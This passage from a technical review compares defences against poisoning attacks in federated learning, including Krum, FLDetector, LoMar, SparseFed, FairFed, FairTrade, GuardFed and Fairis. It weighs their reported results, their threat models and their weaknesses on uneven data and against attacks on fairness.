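On CIFAR-10, with clients that send a single gradient, Krum's average accuracy against attacks on overall performance was 65.8% for i.i.d. data, about 8 points better than plain averaging, which has no defence (57.4%). With uneven data, still under attack, Krum reached 43.9%, about 7 points worse than plain averaging (51.1%). Clipping's accuracy fell only from 65.8% to 63.5%.

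Krum was better than clipping, however, at stopping attacks that target chosen inputs or labels. On the same uneven data, the attackers' success rate was 9.4% under Krum and 52.6% under clipping. But the model trained with Krum classified only 44.6% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 74.7% for the one trained with clipping.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that almost no robust defence exists for non-i.i.d. data, though their own results contain a partial exception. When clients trained for several passes before sending an update, Multi-Krum fell only from 73.6% to 71.5% on uneven CIFAR-10 data. But it fell from 65.5% to 47.0% on MNIST in the same kind of training, so the exception isn't reliable. Strict filtering also slowed some defences so much on uneven data that they needed a lower learning rate.

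### Does a local comparison help minority clients?

LoMar should be less likely than Krum to reject updates from minority clients, because it compares each update only with its nearest neighbours. Several clients with similar unusual data can therefore form their own small cluster. Suppose a second minority client joins the seven and sends (0.8, −0.7), close to U. With $k = 3$, U's score drops from about 15 to about 1.6, which is still above a threshold of 1 but close to the scores of ordinary honest clients.

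This works only if similar clients take part in the same round. If 1% of clients hold a certain kind of data and the server picks 100 clients at random, a client from that group will be the only one of its kind in the round 37% of the time. Its neighbours are then ordinary clients, and it looks as isolated as U does alone. (The tolerance for small clusters also helps colluding attackers, as with the two copies of P.)

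The better results in LoMar's own imbalance tests fit this reasoning. However, there is little evidence from other researchers, and the many false alarms in the LIE test by Lesaignoux and colleagues are evidence against it.

### FLDetector's false alarms

FLDetector reports that detection weakens once the clients' data becomes uneven enough, and that how uneven it must be depends on the attack. The shared Hessian estimate is probably the cause.

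Dou and colleagues tested FLDetector on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, under six attacks. They sorted the clients into ten groups, one per class, and assigned each image to its class's group with probability $q$ and otherwise to another group at random. The data are therefore i.i.d. at $q = 0.1$, while at 0.9 most of a client's images come from one class. Averaged over the six attacks, FLDetector correctly classified 80% of clients at $q = 0.1$, 81% at 0.3, 88% at 0.5, and 89% at both 0.7 and 0.9.

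By this definition, FLDetector performs better as the data becomes more uneven. Yet Dou and colleagues write that heterogeneity makes clients harder to predict, and elsewhere they call a value of 0.1 extreme heterogeneity. If they reversed the scale in the experiment, the numbers would match their explanation, but the results alone can't show which end of the scale means more uneven data.

In a separate test, each client held images from exactly three classes. FLDetector's average detection accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.88 at the default setting of $q = 0.5$, and accuracy fell for five of the six attacks. A detector that never flagged anyone would score 0.70 with this share of attackers, so even 0.88 is less impressive than it sounds.

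The most worrying results come from runs with no attackers, where FLDetector cleared only 52% to 68% of the clients, depending on the dataset, and flagged the rest. On all five datasets, the final model was less accurate without attackers than under an attack designed to lower its accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, for example, its accuracy was 41% without attackers and 49% with them.

One explanation is that, without attackers to fill FLDetector's high-scoring cluster, any split must put honest clients there. The gap statistic should have prevented a split when all clients were honest, so either it failed here or the test ran without it. Dou and colleagues ignored flagged clients only for the current round. FLDetector usually removes them permanently, which would have harmed these honest clients more.

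In the results that Dou and colleagues report for runs with attackers, the columns for false positives and missed attackers seem to be swapped. In one test, FLDetector classified 70% of clients correctly with a stated false positive rate of 1.00. That rate would mean the server flagged every honest client, so it could have been right about at most the 30% who were malicious. The figures are consistent if the columns are exchanged, in which case FLDetector flagged between 0% and 30% of the honest CIFAR-10 clients, depending on the attack.

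### When the detector is worse than nothing

*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* reports far worse results for FLDetector. Its tests covered five datasets and three attacks, with 20% of clients malicious. In 13 of the 15 combinations, FLDetector classified fewer clients correctly than a detector that never flags anyone.

| Attack | Dataset | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
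|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, not scaled up | MNIST | 3.8% | 5% |
| Backdoor, not scaled up | CIFAR-10 | 53.8% | 85% |
| Rare inputs with false labels | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 100% |
| LIE | MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% |

Under the LIE attack, FLDetector misclassified every client because it gave every malicious client a lower suspicion score than any honest client. This may be because LIE attackers build their updates from averages over several clients, which smooths out the noise that makes an honest client hard to predict. Restarting training without the flagged clients would have left only the attackers.

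The two evaluations disagree sharply in places. Dou and colleagues found a detection accuracy of 0.73 against LIE on CIFAR-10, which is close to the accuracy of flagging nobody but well above zero. They also found perfect detection of a CIFAR-10 backdoor, but their attackers scaled up their updates, while the attackers in the table sent theirs at normal size. This probably explains much of the disagreement on backdoors.

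Neither evaluation is fully independent, since they share an author, Minghong Fang, and both present a rival method. But Neil Gong, who co-designed FLDetector, also co-wrote the study with the worse results, so a serious misunderstanding of how to implement FLDetector seems unlikely.

### Clients that rarely return

FLDetector also has trouble with clients that take part only occasionally. Dou and colleagues varied the share of clients that the server picks in each round. Against an attack on overall accuracy, detection fell from 0.96 when all clients took part to 0.75 when the server picked either 80% or 20% of them. Against the scaled-up backdoor, it fell from 1.00 to 0.79 at 20%. For the other four attacks, it changed by 0.05 or less.

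Even when only 20% of clients take part in each round, a client returns every five rounds on average. In SparseFed's CIFAR-10 runs, a client returned only about once in 100 rounds. At that rate, a client's last update would usually be much too old for FLDetector to predict its next one usefully, and a ten-round window would rarely contain more than one of its updates. The server would have almost no record with which to clear an honest phone that is seldom online.

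### What each rule needs

| Rule | Settings to choose | Information the server needs | Must the same clients return? | Compares clients in pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Assumed number of attackers, $f$ | Each update separately | No | Yes |
| SparseFed | Clipping limit $L$, number of coordinates $k$ | Sum of the clipped updates | No | No |
| LoMar | Number of neighbours, bandwidth, threshold | Each update, and which parameters belong to which output label | No | Yes |
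| FLDetector | Length of the history, starting round | Each client's identity and past updates, and past models | Yes | No |

Krum's $f$, the number of attackers it assumes, is hard to choose when the server picks clients at random. If 2% of all clients are malicious, a round of 100 contains two of them on average, but about 1.5% of rounds contain more than five. A server that sets $f = 5$ would therefore underestimate the number of attackers in roughly 37 of 2,400 rounds. With Multi-Krum, a larger $f$ excludes more honest clients' updates. If the server averages $n - f$ updates, it drops $f$ in every round, even when no one is attacking.

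Comparing pairs of updates also takes time. Zhang and colleagues found that Krum, Multi-Krum and several similar rules took 15 to 53 times as long as plain averaging on a small MNIST network.

LoMar needs output labels, so it cannot run on a model that predicts a number, such as a house price. A keyboard model has a label for every word in its vocabulary, and multiplying that many ratios is far more harmful. With 10,000 words, a client only 1% more isolated than its neighbours on each word would get a score of about $10^{43}$.

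FLDetector's server must keep each client's latest update, so its storage grows with the number of clients. For 10,000 clients and the 6.57-million-parameter network in SparseFed's tests, it would need about 260 GB at four bytes per parameter.

SparseFed avoids these requirements and can run under secure aggregation, which makes it the easiest of the four to use with many phones that rarely return. However, a low $L$ shrinks unusual clients' updates the most if those updates are long, and a low $k$, which already reduces overall accuracy, also delays the changes that only those clients need.

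## What would a server have to measure to catch an attack on fairness?

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a defence against fairness poisoning has to operate "on the same axis along which the attack is mounted". The server would then need to measure how an update changes the gap between groups, which the update's L2 distance from other updates doesn't measure.

If the attacker's direction in the million-parameter example widens the gap, a server that could measure the gap precisely would easily catch a shift too small to notice by distance. The seven-client case is harder because Q's value on the gap coordinate isn't far above h1's. A server that measured the right quantity would still have to decide how far an honest client may stray.

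Measuring a fairness gap requires running a model on records that include each person's group and correct label. The server can keep such records, as in GuardFed, or clients can run the model on their own data and report the results, as in FairFed, FairTrade and Fairis.

### Methods built for accidental bias

Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *FairFed*, proposed adjusting clients' weights to reduce bias that arises when clients have different mixes of groups. Each client measures the shared model's equal opportunity gap on its own data, $F_k$, and the server works out the gap over everyone's data, $F$. Client $k$'s weight then changes according to its mismatch, $m_k = |F - F_k|$:

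$$\omega_k^{\text{new}} = \omega_k - \beta\,(m_k - \bar m)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the average mismatch and $\beta$ controls the size of the adjustment. With ten equally weighted clients and $\beta = 1$, a client whose mismatch is 0.05 above average loses half its weight in one round. Clients also debias their own training, for instance by giving some examples more weight. FairFed gives more influence to the debiasing done by clients whose data reflects the overall problem.

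This worked well on Adult when the groups were very unevenly spread and nobody attacked. FairFed reduced the gap from 0.174 under FedAvg to 0.017, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. When clients had similar data, FairFed did about as well as local debiasing alone.

It offered almost no protection in the 2025 Adult test by Kasyap and colleagues. With one malicious client out of ten, the demographic parity gap rose from 0.368 to 0.442, almost the same as under FedAvg, and with two it reached 0.498. They attribute this to the random division of the data. If the gap is roughly the same for every client, their mismatches are nearly equal and the weights hardly change.

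A more basic weakness of the algorithm is that clients score the shared model they receive, not the update they send back. A malicious client with ordinary data gets an ordinary score, however unfair its update is. When the data was divided by attribute, the gap still rose from 0.324 to 0.605 with one malicious client. FairFed's gap was the same as FedAvg's even without an attack, so the local debiasing may also have been missing or ineffective in these experiments.

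In *FairTrade* (Badar, Sikdar and colleagues, 2024), each client minimises its ordinary loss plus $\zeta$ times a penalty for unequal treatment of groups. Clients report their balanced accuracy and local fairness gap along with their updates. The server uses these reports to choose $\zeta$ and the learning rate for the next round, aiming for a good trade-off between accuracy and fairness. It doesn't reject clients or reduce their weight for being biased.

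FairTrade ended with a much smaller demographic parity gap than FairFed on Adult, and the results on the study's other datasets show why. The table gives the gaps under FairTrade.

| Dataset | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.020 | 0.049 | 0.084 |
| Law | 0.010 | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| Default | 0.005 | 0.016 | 0.090 |
| Bank | 0.008 | 0.029 | 0.065 |
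| KDD | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.014 |

The attack still raised the gap. On Bank, two malicious clients added 0.057, more than the 0.036 they added under FedAvg. But the eight or nine honest clients were all training to shrink the gap, so the model started out much fairer and they kept countering the attack. In the simple model where honest training removes a fraction $c$ of the attacker's shift each round, a fairness penalty increases $c$.

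Kasyap and colleagues also ran EAB-FL against FairTrade and FairFed on Adult. The gap rose to only 0.033 with FairTrade and to 0.391 with FairFed, but EAB-FL had little effect in their experiments even without a defence.

FairTrade depends on honest reports from clients. As printed, its formula averages signed gaps, so positive and negative reports can cancel. If nine equally large clients truthfully report a gap of 0.05 and a tenth falsely reports −0.45, the server calculates an average gap of zero and has no basis for strengthening the penalty. This is an inference from the formula. The attack Kasyap and colleagues describe manipulates training, not reports.

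### GuardFed: test each client's model on the server

*GuardFed* (November 2025) assumes that attackers may want to damage both accuracy and fairness, so its server tests for both using a small dataset of its own.

The server starts with real records equal to 1% of the training data and generates synthetic ones equal to another 4%. To do this, it estimates how each feature is distributed and how the features correlate, then samples new records with the same properties. It trains a reference model on this data, weighting each record by

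$$\frac{\Pr(\text{group})\,\Pr(\text{label})}{\Pr(\text{group and label together})}$$

Suppose a third of the people are women and a quarter have high incomes. If sex and income were independent, 8.3% of the records would belong to women with high incomes. If only 4% do, each of those records gets a weight of about 2.1, so the reference model doesn't learn to associate high incomes with men.

In each round, the server makes two measurements for client $n$. $\text{Fair}_n$ is the equal opportunity gap of the client's trained model on the server's data. $\text{Dev}_n$ is the cosine of the angle between the client's update and the reference model's update, with negative values set to zero. The two give a trust score:

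$$\text{Trust}_n = \text{Dev}_n \cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_n}$$

The server drops every client whose score is at or below a threshold and gives the remaining updates equal weight. The parameter $\tau$ controls how heavily unfairness counts.

With $\tau = 5$ and a threshold of 0.2, a client with a cosine of 0.6 and a gap of 0.40 scores 0.08, and the server drops it. If the gap is only 0.10, the score is 0.36 and the client stays, so a quiet attacker can still pass. An honest client with unusual data might have a cosine of 0.2 and a gap of 0.05. It would score 0.16 and lose its place, much as U does under Krum. (These settings are only for illustration, since Li and colleagues don't report their threshold.)

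GuardFed comes with no theorem, so the evidence for it is entirely experimental. The tests used the COMPAS and Adult datasets, with 20 of 100 clients taking part in each round and 20% of them malicious. In one attack, malicious clients swapped the recorded groups in their data. In a combined attack, they also sent updates designed to lower accuracy. In a split version, some malicious clients swapped groups and others sent the accuracy-lowering updates. The table gives equal opportunity gaps for non-i.i.d. data.

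| Attack | GuardFed, COMPAS | Median, COMPAS | GuardFed, Adult | Median, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.033 | 0.065 |
| Swapped groups | 0.004 | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.133 |
| Combined | 0.037 | 0.227 | 0.006 | 0.065 |
| Split | 0.055 | 0.258 | 0.015 | 0.018 |

GuardFed's accuracy stayed between 65% and 66% on COMPAS and around 82% on Adult. Its advantage is large and consistent on COMPAS but less so on Adult, where the median rule did nearly as well against the split attack and better when the data was i.i.d., with a gap of 0.020 compared with GuardFed's 0.051. GuardFed's gap also fell when attackers swapped the groups, as the median's did on COMPAS, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

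Li and colleagues also tested malicious shares of up to 50%. Accuracy varied by less than 1.5 percentage points, and the gap peaked at about 0.08 on Adult and 0.05 on COMPAS. Setting $\tau = 50$, which puts a very strong emphasis on fairness, made the model fail completely under the split attack.

Li and colleagues didn't test GuardFed against EAB-FL or compare GuardFed with Krum, SparseFed, LoMar or FLDetector. EAB-FL makes the attacking client's model worse for one group, so the fairness measurement should change. Whether it would change enough to reveal the attack depends on how unfair honest clients' models are, and the paper doesn't report how many honest clients the server dropped.

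### Fairis: less weight for a more biased client

Trivedi and colleagues introduced Fairis in August 2026. Each client trains its model, measures that model's equal opportunity gap on its own data, and sends this score, $F_k$, with its update. The server clips the update to a maximum length $C$ and gives the client the weight

$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - F_k}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

where $\eta$ is slightly above 1. In the paper's example, three clients have scores of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.18. With $\eta = 1.01$, their weights are 0.09, 0.44 and 0.47. A larger $\eta$ makes the weights more equal.

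Fairis uses the score itself, whereas FairFed uses the score's difference from the overall gap. Trivedi and colleagues analyse a version of FairFed that scores each client's own model, and show that an attacker could gain weight by training its model to match the overall gap. The gain was small when honest clients were fair. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, the attacker had to give up most of its bias to raise its weight from 0.342 to only 0.349.

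The provable limit on a malicious client's influence follows directly from the weights and the clipping. If client 0 is malicious, its contribution to the shared model's change satisfies

$$\lVert \omega_0 \Delta_0 \rVert_2 \;\le\; \frac{C\,(\eta - F_0)}{\sum_j (\eta - F_j)}$$

The right-hand side falls as $F_0$ rises, provided the other clients' scores stay the same. Trivedi and colleagues also prove that every client keeps some weight, that a biased client can't get as much weight as a perfectly fair one would in its place, and that a colluding group loses total weight when any member becomes more biased. One of them checked the main results in Lean, a proof assistant. The threat model behind the theorems has five assumptions:

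- Fewer than half of the clients are malicious.
- Every client, including a malicious one, reports its true fairness score.
- Attackers may see the shared model but not other clients' private data.
- The server follows the procedure.
- A malicious client's accuracy stays close to the honest level.

The method depends most on the second assumption, that clients report their scores honestly. If the client with a score of 0.85 in the example reported 0 instead, its weight would rise from 0.09 to 0.38, more than an equal share. Trivedi and colleagues call honest reporting their most serious limitation. They note that authenticating the sender isn't enough, because the server needs evidence that the client calculated the score correctly. They are working on cryptographic proofs and on spot checks of reported scores. A proof of correct calculation would not show that the client had used genuine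 data.

Even if every client reports honestly, a mildly biased attacker loses little weight. Suppose nine clients score 0.20 and the tenth scores 0.30. With $\eta = 1.01$, the tenth client's weight is 0.089 instead of 0.1.

### How Fairis did

The attack experiments had three clients, one of them malicious. They used the German Credit, Adult and Taiwan Credit datasets, the last of which contains 30,000 credit card records. In most runs, the clients shared only part of the network and kept the final layers private. The attacker trained to increase the difference between the groups' average predictions, and the experiments tested several attack strengths. Equal weighting would have given the attacker a weight of 0.333.

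| Dataset | Attack strength | Difference in attacker's accuracy | Attacker's weight under Fairis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.198 |
| Taiwan | 1 | 0.038 | 0.152 |
| German | 0.25 | 0.040 | 0.324 |
| German | 1 | 0.070 | 0.118 |
| Adult | 0.5 | 0.183 | 0.335 |
| Adult | 2 | 0.201 | 0.183 |

The Taiwan results are the best evidence for Fairis. The attacker lost almost no accuracy, so an accuracy check would have missed it. Fairis still cut the attacker's weight by 41% at strength 0.5 and by 54% at strength 1.

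On Adult, the attacker got slightly more than an equal share of the weight at every strength below 2. The formula gives a client more than $1/K$ of the weight, where $K$ is the number of clients, whenever its score is below the average, and here the honest clients' models were very unfair. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off. A rule that compares scores with the overall level can adapt to an unfair population, but attackers can exploit the comparison. Fairis avoids that problem but can give an attacker more than an equal share for being only slightly less unfair than everyone else.

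Giving the attacker a lower weight doesn't necessarily make the honest clients' models fairer. At attack strength 2, their average gap on Taiwan was 0.409 under Fairis, 0.485 under FedAvg and 0.542 under equal weighting. On Adult, it was higher under Fairis (0.510) than under equal weighting (0.479). For German Credit, the text gives 0.364 under Fairis and 0.390 under FedAvg, but the results table gives 0.386 and 0.378, which reverses the order. The results for quieter attacks cover only the attacker, not the honest clients' gaps, so they don't show whether Fairis protects anyone from a stealthy attack. Each setting had only three runs.

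Trivedi and colleagues say their attack simulates the threat posed by EAB-FL and by Kasyap and colleagues' attack, but they didn't run EAB-FL. They compared Fairis with FedAvg, equal weighting and FairFed, not with any of the four rules. They call FairTrade the strongest published baseline and say a direct comparison with it is the most important experiment missing from their paper.

### Small groups make noisy measurements

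The version of Adult that Trivedi and colleagues used has 30,162 records. If a server held 1% of them, as in GuardFed, it would have about 300, of which 75 would be true positives. Suppose 15 of these are women and 60 are men, and the model finds 80% of the positives in both groups. The standard error of the measured gap is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{15} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{60}} \approx 0.12$$

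A model with no gap could easily appear to have a gap of 0.1. The server would need about 6,400 records, a fifth of the dataset, to reduce the standard error to 0.025.

Synthetic records can make the measurement look more stable, but they don't solve this problem, because the server generates them from the same 300 people and repeats whatever is unrepresentative about those people. Comparisons between clients are more reliable than the gaps themselves, because the server tests every client's model on the same records and some of the error cancels.

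Li and colleagues reply that GuardFed needs only a small dataset. In their tests on Adult, the gap under the split attack was about 0.07 when the server's data was 4% the size of the full dataset and about 0.01 at 10%. They consider even the 0.07 gap good compared with other methods. But their real records came from the training data, which is the best case. A server that collected its own records might have hardly any from a group that only a few clients serve.

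Clients that measure gaps on their own data face the same problem on a smaller scale. A phone may hold no positive examples from one of the groups, which leaves its gap undefined. FairFed then substitutes the difference between the client's accuracy and the overall accuracy, which may be unrelated to fairness.

Local scores can also hide a large overall gap. Suppose the shared model finds every true positive at one hospital and none at another. Each hospital measures a gap of zero because the model treats both groups there alike. But if the first hospital has 99 of group A's 100 positives and the second has 99 of group B's 100, the overall true positive rates are 0.99 and 0.01. Trivedi and colleagues prove that this gap of 0.98 is possible when every local score is zero. Fairis would give both hospitals equal weight. FairFed's server would calculate the overall gap correctly from the group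 counts, but both hospitals' local gaps would differ from it by the same amount, so their weights wouldn't change.

### Which groups, and which harm?

The server has to decide in advance which groups to compare. If it compares men with women, an attacker can make the model worse for older women and better for younger ones without changing the measured gap. The server also has to choose which errors to count. The equal opportunity gap counts only missed positives, so it doesn't detect an attack that gives one group more false positives. In a model that predicts reoffending, false positives are people wrongly labeled as likely to reoffend.

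GuardFed and Fairis both use a single attribute with two values. Both papers list attributes with more values as future work, and Trivedi and colleagues also list combinations of attributes. Checking more groups would catch some attacks that a two-group check misses, but each group would be smaller and its measured gap noisier. With enough comparisons, some honest client would look biased by chance.

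### Measuring fairness without seeing the updates

GuardFed can't run under secure aggregation, because the server has to test every client's model separately. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that Fairis could work with secure aggregation if the scores were also aggregated securely. Currently, clients send their scores in plain text, so the server can see which clients have the most biased models, though not the group counts behind the scores.

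FairFed was designed for secure aggregation. Its server learns only sums, and clients calculate their own weights and apply them before masking their updates. This protects privacy, but a malicious client could apply any weight and the server couldn't check it.

Even sums can reveal something about individuals when a group is small. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (Ali, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) has clients add random noise to their group counts before encrypting them. At the paper's privacy setting, if one person can change a count by at most 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8. When the counts from 100 clients are summed, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 28. That is negligible for a group of 10,000 people but is 14% of a group of 200.

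A server could also test only the combined model. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), clients report the shared model's loss on their own data, and the server uses these reports to adjust the reputations of the clients that took part in the previous round, without needing to see individual updates. As designed, this method would probably miss a fairness attack because it relies on the average loss. A server could instead ask for group counts and track the overall gap between groups from round to round. This wouldn't identify which client had widened the gap, but malicious clients would appear more often than chance would predict in the rounds when it widened.

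None of these studies tested that combination. It would have one advantage over Fairis, where a client can control its own weight by lying about its score. The server could limit a lying client's influence by capping how many people each client can report. A client with 1% of a group's true positives could then change that group's measured rate by at most one percentage point. The cap would give much less protection to a group whose members are nearly all at one client, because that client's report would largely determine the measured gap.
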